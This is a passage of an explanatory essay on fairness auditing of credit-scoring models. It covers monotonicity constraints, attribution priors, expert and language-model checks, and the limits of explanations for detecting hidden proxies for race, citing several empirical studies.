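| Two | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Each column rises, and each row rises from left to right. But a borrower with one late payment of each length has a total of 3.9. If she lets the shortest delay run for another month, she has two payments 60–89 days late and one over 90 days late, for a total of 3.4, so paying later lowers her predicted odds of default by 39%.

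The same thing happened with criminal records. A model trained to predict reoffending scored someone with one felony and one misdemeanour at 0.50, and someone with two felonies at 0.37.

Chen and Ye solve this by letting the related inputs interact while keeping them separate from the other inputs. In the resulting credit model, the two borrowers score 3.1 and 3.2, in the right order. The model had an AUC of 80.2%, compared with 80.0% for the earlier model and 79.5% for an unrestricted network, so the stricter requirement did not reduce accuracy.

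They enforce the requirement with penalties at a grid of points and acknowledge that they cannot yet certify the result. For counts of late payments, though, certification should be easy, because the three inputs affect the score only through their own part of the model. If each count runs from 0 to 10, a computer can check all 1,331 combinations.

The law does not specify which pairs of inputs need such a rule. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* identifies two common grounds, the time since an event and its severity. Severity has both a moral and a predictive justification, since a more serious event is usually a better predictor of future behaviour.

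### Constraints as ethical rules

Wang and Maya Gupta propose ethical rules, such as not penalising good attributes, that restrict how a model may respond to one person. Most research on fairness in machine learning instead compares outcomes between groups.

An ordinary model can easily learn to penalise better qualifications. In one study, researchers trained a small neural network on data from 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam, using only undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores. Among students with a test score of 15, the network gave those with a grade average of 2.7 a better chance of passing than those with 3.5. A model constrained never to penalise higher grades or test scores was just as accurate, at 94.97% compared with 94.89%.

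In data on 30,000 credit-card users in Taiwan, the unconstrained model predicted that people five or six months behind on their bills were less likely to default than people two or three months behind. Only 122 of the training examples were three or more months behind, so this was probably noise. When the model had two inputs, a constraint removed the pattern with almost no loss of accuracy. With 24 inputs and six constraints, accuracy on new cases fell from 82.02% to 80.86%, which Wang and Gupta attribute to chance because accuracy on the training data barely changed.

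In these examples, the ethical rule also corrected a probable mistake, but ethical rules can conflict with predictive accuracy. Wang and Gupta imagine a model trained on résumé ratings from people who discriminated against older candidates. A rule against penalising experience would make the model worse at predicting those ratings, so its measured accuracy would fall in a test on similar ratings.

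The rules apply only when all other inputs are equal, so they do not guarantee anything about group averages. A model that never gives a poorer school a lower score than an otherwise identical richer one may still give poorer schools lower scores on average if they differ in other ways. Wang and Gupta prove that the gap in average scores is limited by how much the groups' other inputs differ. In an experiment with 619,327 requests for school funding, constraints favouring poorer schools and projects that reached more students reduced the largest such gap from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points without reducing AUC.

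### The cost in accuracy

Koklev made the most systematic measurement for credit. He trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, with and without monotonicity constraints on five public datasets. For comparison, he also trained models with every constraint reversed, so that higher debts, for example, could only lower the predicted risk. Losses are percentages of the unconstrained model's AUC:

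| Dataset | Cases | Inputs constrained | Loss, expected direction | Loss, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | About 4% |
| German loans | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

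The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets, while reversing them made the models much worse, which is good evidence that the expected directions were right. A lender could use the same comparison to test its own expectations, but it would be less informative with few loans. Reversing the constraints on the German data had no statistically significant effect, so the comparison could not have detected a mistaken expectation there.

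The exception is the Polish data, where the constraints increased the error of the predicted probabilities by 12.9%. The loss measured by AUC was much smaller, and reversing the constraints did not make the AUC much worse. Koklev suspects that there were too many constraints for so few companies. Alternatively, some of the 41 expectations may have been wrong once the other inputs were held fixed.

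In the earlier example of credit-card balances and limits, the correct weight on the limit was −0.5. An analyst who required that weight to be zero or more would get weights of 0 on the limit and 0.6 on balances. The model would then explain 36% of the variation in losses, down from 45% without the requirement.

Koklev did not test neural networks, but other results suggest that the choice of constrained network makes little difference to accuracy on loans. On a dataset of about 490,000 loans with five constrained inputs, Liu and colleagues' certified network was 65.2% accurate, while a deep lattice network and a network without negative weights each reached 65.1%. Krasnov and colleagues report 65.49% for their network and 65.47% for the closest rival on a benchmark with the same name as that dataset. All of these models were constrained, so the figures do not show how accurate an unconstrained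 network would have been.

### Training against explanations

Monotonicity cannot express the expectation that an input is irrelevant. One way to impose that is to penalise the model's explanations during training, as *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) proposes. The explanation can be the slope of the output in each input, which measures how much a tiny change in that input would affect the prediction. The training program then minimises

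prediction error + λ · Σ (A · slope)²

The sum runs over all borrowers and inputs. The analyst sets A to 1 where an input should not matter and to 0 elsewhere, and λ sets how heavily violations count. This penalty discourages any slope where A is 1, whereas the penalty in Liu and colleagues' method applies only to slopes with the wrong sign. The analyst can also mark an input as irrelevant for some borrowers and not others, which is impossible when deleting a column.

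A slope penalty can miss a model's dependence on an input, because a slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a borrower. Suppose half of all borrowers have an input x of 0.2 and half have 0.8, and the model's output is 1/(1 + e^(−100(x − 0.5))). The prediction depends entirely on the input, since the output is almost exactly 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. But the slope at both values is less than one ten-billionth, so the penalty is practically zero.

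Erion and colleagues (2021) use a more robust explanation called expected gradients. It compares a borrower with randomly chosen other borrowers, averages the slopes along the straight line between them, and multiplies the result by the difference in the input. In the example, a borrower at 0.8 differs from half of the others, and the output changes by 1 along each of those lines, so the input gets an attribution of 0.5, which a penalty would detect.

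An attribution prior is any expectation about these scores, not only that an input is irrelevant. For instance, if the lender expects late payments in neighbouring months, such as March and April, to matter about equally, it could penalise large differences between their attributions.

Experts may also have a view about which of several overlapping inputs a model should rely on. *Learning Credible Models* (2018) introduced the EYE penalty ("expert yielded estimates") for linear models in this situation. If u is the sum of the absolute weights on inputs that experts do not already credit, and k² is the sum of the squared weights on inputs they do credit, the penalty is

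u + √(u² + k²)

If two inputs carry identical information and need a combined weight of 1, the penalty is 1 when all the weight is on the input that experts credit, about 1.21 when the weight is divided equally, and 2 when it is all on the other input. The model therefore uses the input that experts credit. If experts credit both inputs, the penalty for an equal division is only 0.71, so the model spreads the weight between them. An input that experts don't credit can still receive weight if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

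As with the manual scorecard, a match with expectations is not independent evidence for a model trained with any of these penalties.

### Comparing experts with the data

Disagreement between experts and data can be more useful than enforced agreement. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas et al. (2020) used intensive-care records to derive 126 rules for predicting hospital deaths. Each rule described a group of patients by a few conditions. Fifteen clinicians judged how each group's risk compared with that of all the patients, without relying on the model's answer. The researchers compared these judgments with the actual death rates.

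The clinicians' assessments matched the data for most rules. By examining the rules with the largest differences, the researchers found two faults in the data, a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder. Leaving out rules with large differences improved predictions for patients outside the original sample and reduced the amount of training data the model needed.

The lender could ask loan officers to judge rules such as "more than three late payments and less than a year in the current job". Rules are easier to judge than a network's weights, and they can describe combinations of inputs. But the officers can judge only combinations that someone has extracted and written as rules, and with several hundred inputs, most combinations would be left out.

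### Detecting surprises automatically

Asking people about every relationship is slow. Qu and colleagues, whose review classifiers treated "problems" as a sign of a positive review, tested whether a language model could answer instead. They took the 200 words most predictive of each sentiment in each of five product categories. For each word, they gave the model, BART, two sentences, one saying that the word was positive in Amazon reviews of such products and one saying that it was negative. BART output a probability for each sentence.

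The method flags a word as paradoxical if a classifier treats it as strong evidence of a positive review but BART gives less than a 20% probability that it is positive. To check BART against human intuition, Qu and colleagues asked 300 people to judge 600 words, with five judgments per word. The correlation between BART's probabilities and people's answers was 0.91.

The participants then tried to work out what other, unintuitive words predicted. Without help, they were right half the time, no better than guessing. A chart of how often each word appeared in positive and negative reviews made their answers more accurate, but they did not find it significantly more understandable or trustworthy than no help. They did best with both the chart and examples. Phrases such as "no more problems", for instance, help explain what "problems" predicted.

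A lender could similarly ask a current language model whether each input should raise or lower the risk of default, then review the relationships where the credit model differs. This would be cheap enough to cover thousands of pairs of inputs. However, the high correlation was for everyday words, which most people have intuitions about, so it is weak evidence that a language model would give useful expectations about, say, the effect of a higher credit limit among borrowers with equal balances. Language models can also reproduce prejudice, as the experiments on dialect showed, and an expectation based on prejudice could make a discriminatory relationship look normal.

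### Testing sensitivity to a concept

Some expectations concern concepts that no single input measures. The lender might expect signs of a recent job loss to raise the risk score, though it has no column for job loss. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018) introduced concept activation vectors for such cases. The analyst collects examples of the concept, in this case borrowers known to have lost their jobs, and a random sample of other borrowers, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's representation of them. The concept activation vector is the direction in that representation that leads most directly from the random sample toward the concept examples.

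The analyst then measures whether the output rises in that direction. Suppose the direction for job loss is (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier network, where the risk score is h₁ + h₂, h₁ measures debts and h₂ measures late payments. Moving one unit that way raises the score by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, as expected. This test changes the representation slightly, whereas concept erasure removes information about the concept.

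The usual summary is the share of cases whose output would rise. In this small network, the share is 100%, because the score responds to the hidden units in the same way for everyone. A single result of 100% is not conclusive, because a random direction would also give 100% about half the time, and 0% otherwise. The method therefore repeats the test with many random samples and compares the results with those for "concepts" that are random sets of borrowers. If the direction for job loss gives 100% nearly every time while the random ones split about evenly between 0% and 100%, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

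The random comparison does not show that the direction measures only the intended concept. If most of the borrowers who lost their jobs came from one town where a factory had closed, the classifier might separate them partly by town, and the analyst would be measuring the network's response to both job loss and town.

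## Whether matching expectations shows that no protected attribute is hidden

Suppose the lender's model affects nobody's predicted risk in an unexpected direction, and reviewers who read explanations of individual decisions find nothing odd. The lender might conclude that the model is not inferring race. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- A hidden proxy would show up as a surprising relationship.
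- The explanations that reviewers read describe the model accurately.
- Reviewers would notice a relationship that stands in for race.
- Removing a surprising input would stop the model from inferring race.

The last one matters only if the analysts found something and removed it. Researchers often claim that explanations make models fairer, but the frequency of these claims is not evidence that they are true. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) sorted the claims in 175 articles into seven types.

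### A proxy with no surprising parts

Take the earlier example of 100 independent inputs, each averaging 0.2 standard deviations higher in group B than in group A. Suppose that they all measure minor financial strain, such as overdrafts and late bills, so the analysts expect each of them to raise the predicted risk. Suppose also that the groups are equal in size and that 10% of A and 20% of B default, whatever their inputs. The inputs are then useful only as clues to race. If S is the sum of an applicant's inputs, on a scale where group A averages 0, the best prediction is

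risk = 10% + 10% × 1/(1 + e^(−(0.2S − 2)))

The fraction is the probability that the applicant belongs to B. Increasing any input raises every applicant's predicted risk, so the model passes both a sign test and a monotonicity test. The effects are also modest. For an applicant equally likely to belong to either group, raising one input by a standard deviation raises the predicted risk from 15.0% to 15.5%. Yet the model only infers race, and its score separates the groups with an AUC of 0.92.

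In a second population with the same inputs, financial strain itself could lead to default at exactly the rate the formula gives, with race making no further difference. The same formula would still give the best prediction. Any test that examines only the model must therefore give the same result for both populations, even though the model works by inferring race in only one of them. Adding more expectations would not help. The lender would have to find out the race of some borrowers and check whether race still predicts default among those with the same score.

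The example is artificial, but the two directions could plausibly agree in practice. Past discrimination can leave a group with more debts, lower incomes and a higher default rate. An input that indicates membership of that group then also indicates default, as the analysts already expected.

Expectation tests catch some proxies. A model that used the pair of inputs in the XOR example to give group B higher risks would violate monotonicity in both, because the direction of each input's effect depends on the other's value. The tests would also catch a proxy built from inputs that should be irrelevant, such as the hour of the application. But they work best against pure interactions, which are probably less common in loan data than accumulated clues.

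### What attributions leave out

Reviewers usually see attributions, which measure how much each input contributed to one applicant's score, and seldom see the whole model. Two of the most common attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are both complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in a comparison group. Linear means that in a model without interactions, each input gets the attribution it would get by itself.

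Completeness sounds reassuring, but it does not tell a reviewer how the model responds to changes. Suppose a model has one input, the number of late payments, and the comparison group contains equal numbers of borrowers with zero, one, two, three and four. The table gives the predicted risks under three models, and the attribution for an applicant with two late payments:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Attribution |
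|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 10% | +5 points |
| Model 2 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% | +5 points |
| Model 3 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 0 |

The applicant gets the same attribution from Models 1 and 2, but a third late payment would raise her risk by 10 points in Model 1 and lower it by 10 points in Model 2. In Model 3 her attribution is zero, although every late payment adds 5 points. The attribution compares her with the average borrower, so it doesn't show how her risk would change if her record changed.

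Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. If a class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks easily are, then for any two ways of responding to small changes in an input, it contains one model that behaves in each way, and both give the applicant the same attribution. A reviewer who has only the attributions therefore has no guarantee of doing better than guessing whether raising the input raises the score, or whether the input matters at all.

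This is a worst-case result, and networks trained in practice might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on eight datasets, including one of credit applications. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the output, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. There was no way to know beforehand where they would work.

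The dependable alternative is to change the inputs and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would usually be enough to find out whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs, provided that its output cannot change faster than its inputs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so testing several hundred together is infeasible, but testing a single input takes little computation. The certificates described in the previous section do not depend on attributions.

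Different methods can also explain the same prediction differently. For a score of x₁x₂², where both inputs are 1 for the applicant and 0 for the reference, SHAP credits each input with half of the score, while Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with a third and x₂ with two thirds. Both sets of attributions add up to the score, and nothing in the model determines which is right.

Equally accurate models can have different explanations too. Suppose that everyone in one district, and nobody else, uses a particular bank branch. One model lowers the scores of people who use the branch, and another lowers the scores of people who live in the district by the same amount, so each applicant gets the same score from both. A reviewer might accept the first model's explanation but object to the second's. A lender that kept retraining until the explanations looked acceptable could therefore switch from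 the second model to the first without changing how it treats anyone.

A natural way to handle combinations is to give attributions to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that grouped attributions can succeed. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes one such method, which splits the value of every hidden unit into a part due to a chosen group of inputs and a remainder. In the phrase "not very good", it scores "very good" as positive and the whole phrase as negative. Someone has to choose the group unless the automatic version is used. That version joins inputs that interact strongly, so it misses accumulated clues, as do the interaction detectors described earlier.

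Singh and colleagues also distinguish how well a model fits the data from how well an explanation fits the model. An explanation can match expectations without fitting the model, because a poor description of a bad model may still sound sensible. They suggest testing explanation methods on simulated data where the researcher knows the true relationships. The lender could simulate applicants whose inputs predict default only through race, train a network on them and check whether its explanations reveal this, though they would not for the population described above.

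*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey from May 2026, concludes that explanations added after training cannot reliably certify a model's fairness when the auditor can only run the model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call such explanations "fool's gold" and prefer models that people can read directly, even though these are sometimes less accurate. A readable model would remove the doubt about whether its explanation is faithful, but its learned relationships could still each match expectations while together encoding a protected attribute.

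Written explanations from language models are no safer. In the résumé experiments described earlier, the models' explanations did not reveal their bias.

### Whether reviewers notice

An accurate explanation helps only if someone recognises what it means. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited 350 people in the United States online to judge whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. The borrowers' profiles came from Prosper, a lending website, but the researchers added an invented gender or university to each. They arranged the data so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time. One model received the borrower's gender, while another received the university instead and learned to rate graduates of women's colleges lower.

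Each participant saw ten applicants with the model's predictions, which favoured three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed. The researchers then told participants that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and everyone judged ten more applicants. Some of those with the university model also learned which colleges had mostly female students, while the rest heard only that models can discriminate through proxies. There were six conditions, counting the versions with and without charts.

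| | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Charts alone | More people noticed unfairness, but they approved fewer women | No significant change in noticing, and they approved fewer women |
| Disclosure without charts | No significant change | People noticed more if they learned which colleges were women's colleges, but their decisions were no fairer |
| Disclosure with charts | They approved more women, but the relative gap did not shrink significantly | They noticed more, and the gap shrank |

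The charts therefore made decisions less fair whether or not people noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a model's predictions, and the participants' comments fit this. Participants relied on their own impressions of a college when they had no charts, but some adopted the model's view when charts were shown. One wrote of a women's college graduate that "The applicant didn't go to a good college". Another, who knew about the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". A third suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the chart.

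People's decisions were fairer than the model's in every condition, and the participants were not loan officers, who might do better. But a women's college is a very obvious proxy, because it is a single named input that many people recognise. If reviewers miss it, they are unlikely to recognise race in a chart of a hundred small contributions that each seem sensible. People who generally trusted AI more were also less likely to notice the bias when it came through the university, though not when it came through gender.

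Disclosure worked better than charts, but the researchers could disclose the link between college and gender because they had created it. The lender would first have to discover the link, which it hoped the reviewers would do.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found a similar dependence on prior knowledge. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers were flawed because they relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to training images. The researchers warned only some participants about such signals. These are the median ratings:

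| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw an explanation but no warning were somewhat less keen on the flawed models, but did not reject them. Among people who were warned, only those who saw concept activation scores rejected the models. That method tests only concepts that the analyst names, so it is useful for checking a suspicion that someone already has.

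Highlighted pixels also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues showed sound models images that contained a text tag, and compared the resulting highlights with those expected from a model that relied on the tag. The similarity was between 0.41 and 0.81, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1, so a reviewer could easily have concluded that a sound model relied on the tag.

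*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious signals, and proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation on this task. But all these experiments use signals that a researcher put in one place in an image, whereas a proxy for a protected attribute can be spread over an applicant's whole record, with no single place for a reviewer to check.

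### Removing the surprising input

Hellman argues that the problem remains even if the reviewers find something odd and the lender deletes it. If the law banned ZIP codes, a model would use other inputs that correlate with race, perhaps slightly less well, and if the law banned those too, it would use others.

How much worse the substitutes are depends on how much they overlap. For example, a model might use one surprising input alongside the 100 ordinary ones, such as the type of web browser an applicant uses, measured on a scale where the groups differ by a full standard deviation. This input has an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for each of the others. In this example, we assume it is unrelated to the others within each group.

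| Inputs available | AUC for race, ordinary inputs independent | AUC for race, ordinary inputs correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Browser alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Browser and 100 ordinary inputs | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 100 ordinary inputs | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Deleting the browser removes little of the information about race when the ordinary inputs are independent, but a large part of it when they overlap. Hellman's argument is therefore right about the direction of the effect but does not show that substitutes will always be good. When Datta and colleagues deleted the column that revealed marital status in the experiment described earlier, the retrained tree contained another proxy, but a weak one.

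Deletion also makes it harder for the next review to find whatever the model still infers about race, because the retrained model has only ordinary inputs left and may pass every expectation test. The lender should measure how well the remaining inputs predict race, and how far the new score depends on that prediction, instead of treating a clean review as confirmation that nothing is hidden.

Adding inputs is sometimes better than removing them, because richer data can reduce how much inferring race improves a model's predictions, as Selbst and Barocas (2018) also point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. For the lender, adding information about savings might reduce the model's reliance on inferred race more than deleting the browser input would.

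### The case for checking anyway

Expectation tests are still good at finding faults unrelated to race, such as the miscoded heart rates in the pneumonia data. They can also expose a confounder, such as the one behind the asthma pattern. A model with such faults may harm some groups more than others, so fixing them can make the model fairer even if nobody was looking for a proxy.

Expectations also help in choosing between models that fit the data equally well. If one model relies on income and another on something that happened to correlate with income among past borrowers, the first is more likely to keep working when circumstances change. This is a good reason to prefer the first model, but it doesn't show that the model contains no information about race, since income may also reveal race.

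A pass is at least weak evidence that a model has no hidden proxy, but only if models with hidden proxies fail more often than others. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all lenders' models contain a proxy for race, and that 90% of those without one and 80% of those with one pass the test. A pass then raises the chance that a model has no proxy from 50% to just 53%. A failure is more informative, since it raises the chance that the model has a proxy from 50% to 67%. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates for loan models, but the example of financial strain suggests that many models with proxies would pass.

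The strongest reply is that the check makes someone give a reason. If an analyst has to explain why the web browser should affect repayment, a poor answer may prompt the lender to investigate. The legal scholars Grimmelmann and Westreich would make such explanations a legal requirement. As Selbst and Barocas describe it, their example is a hiring model that uses musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and a protected attribute. If the employer cannot explain why musical taste predicts performance, the law would presume that the model is inferring the protected attribute. This puts the burden of explanation on the employer, which has the data. But the presumption applies only when the relationship is hard to explain, and an employer or lender can easily explain why it uses years of experience or late payments.

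### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

Selbst and Barocas think the demand for explanation confuses two problems. A model is inscrutable if it is too complex for a person to work out how it would respond to given inputs, as deep networks usually are. It is nonintuitive if people can understand its rule but can't sensibly explain why the rule holds. An example is a one-line rule that people who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs.

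Most laws and technical methods address the inscrutability of models. US lenders, for instance, must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the official sample form that Selbst and Barocas describe lists 24 possible reasons, including "length of employment". Readers then judge by intuition whether a reason is acceptable, generally without acknowledging that this is a separate step. A lender using the model that inferred race from financial strain could give an ordinary reason for every rejection.

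Intuition works in the famous cases because the answer is obvious once someone looks. Besides the asthma pattern, Selbst and Barocas discuss a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. Everyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, and can guess that photographers often find wolves in snowy places. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they checked the source, and the explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

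Other relationships are strange but not obviously right or wrong. If the pneumonia model had relied on a history of skin cancer instead of asthma, even a doctor might not have known whether the relationship made sense. Computer scientists tend to keep such relationships, while the legal scholars would discard them. Selbst and Barocas object that both groups do so without evaluating the relationship. Musical taste, for example, might predict job performance because an unknown characteristic unrelated to race or sex affects both. Requiring relationships to be causal would not make them intuitive, since the true causes of human behaviour can be as odd as correlations.

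They propose also examining how people built the model. Developers would document what can't be seen in the finished formula, such as the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. When people can't tell by intuition whether a rule is reasonable, these records could show whether the developers took care. The lender would record why it chose repayment as the outcome, where each expectation came from, which models it rejected, and whether it ever tested the scores against race.

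Documentation cannot reveal a proxy that the developers never found, but unlike intuition, it can show whether they looked for one and what they did if they found it. This matters for a rule based on intention, such as the current US credit rule, because the finished weights contain no evidence of intent. Documentation could also discourage testing, since a lender that finds a proxy and keeps it creates a record that a plaintiff could use.

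### When the expectation is the problem

Reviewers can also reject relationships that are accurate and harmless. Qu and colleagues mention a study in which the word "Chicago" was a strong sign that a review of a Chicago hotel was fake. They also cite evidence that people lose trust in a model when its explanations puzzle them, and that pathologists who disagreed with an explanation became confused and doubted themselves.

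In lending, this mistake can harm the people whom the review should protect. Suppose that 20% of applicants regularly send money to relatives abroad, and that 6% of them default, compared with 12% of other applicants with similar finances. Perhaps people who send money budget more carefully. A reviewer who sees the payments only as a drain on income expects them to raise the predicted risk, and deletes the input because the model does the opposite. If nothing else in the data replaces that input, the model predicts a 10.8% risk for both groups. For the people who send money, many of them immigrants, that is almost double their actual default rate. Requiring the model never to lower the predicted risk for such payments would have the same effect.

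An expectation may also be a prejudice. A loan officer who believes that people from a certain neighbourhood are unreliable will find nothing odd in a model that gives them lower scores. A review that flags only surprising results will pass this model and flag one that treats the neighbourhood fairly. Adding reviewers does not help if they share the belief.

Enforcing the expectation during training can make the problem worse. If the model is constrained so that the neighbourhood can never lower the predicted risk, it can use evidence against the residents but not evidence in their favour. If the data by chance made the residents look riskier than they are, the model would learn that error, but it could not learn an equal error in the other direction. Across many neighbourhoods and retrained models, the errors would therefore tend to go against the people the analysts distrusted.

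Past loans can show that the loan officer's prejudice is wrong if the residents repay as often as similar borrowers elsewhere and the lender has approved enough of them to compare. But if the residents default more often because past discrimination left them with less wealth, the loan data will match his expectation. Even with an accurate model that matches expectations, the lender would still have to decide whether the neighbourhood may count against an applicant.
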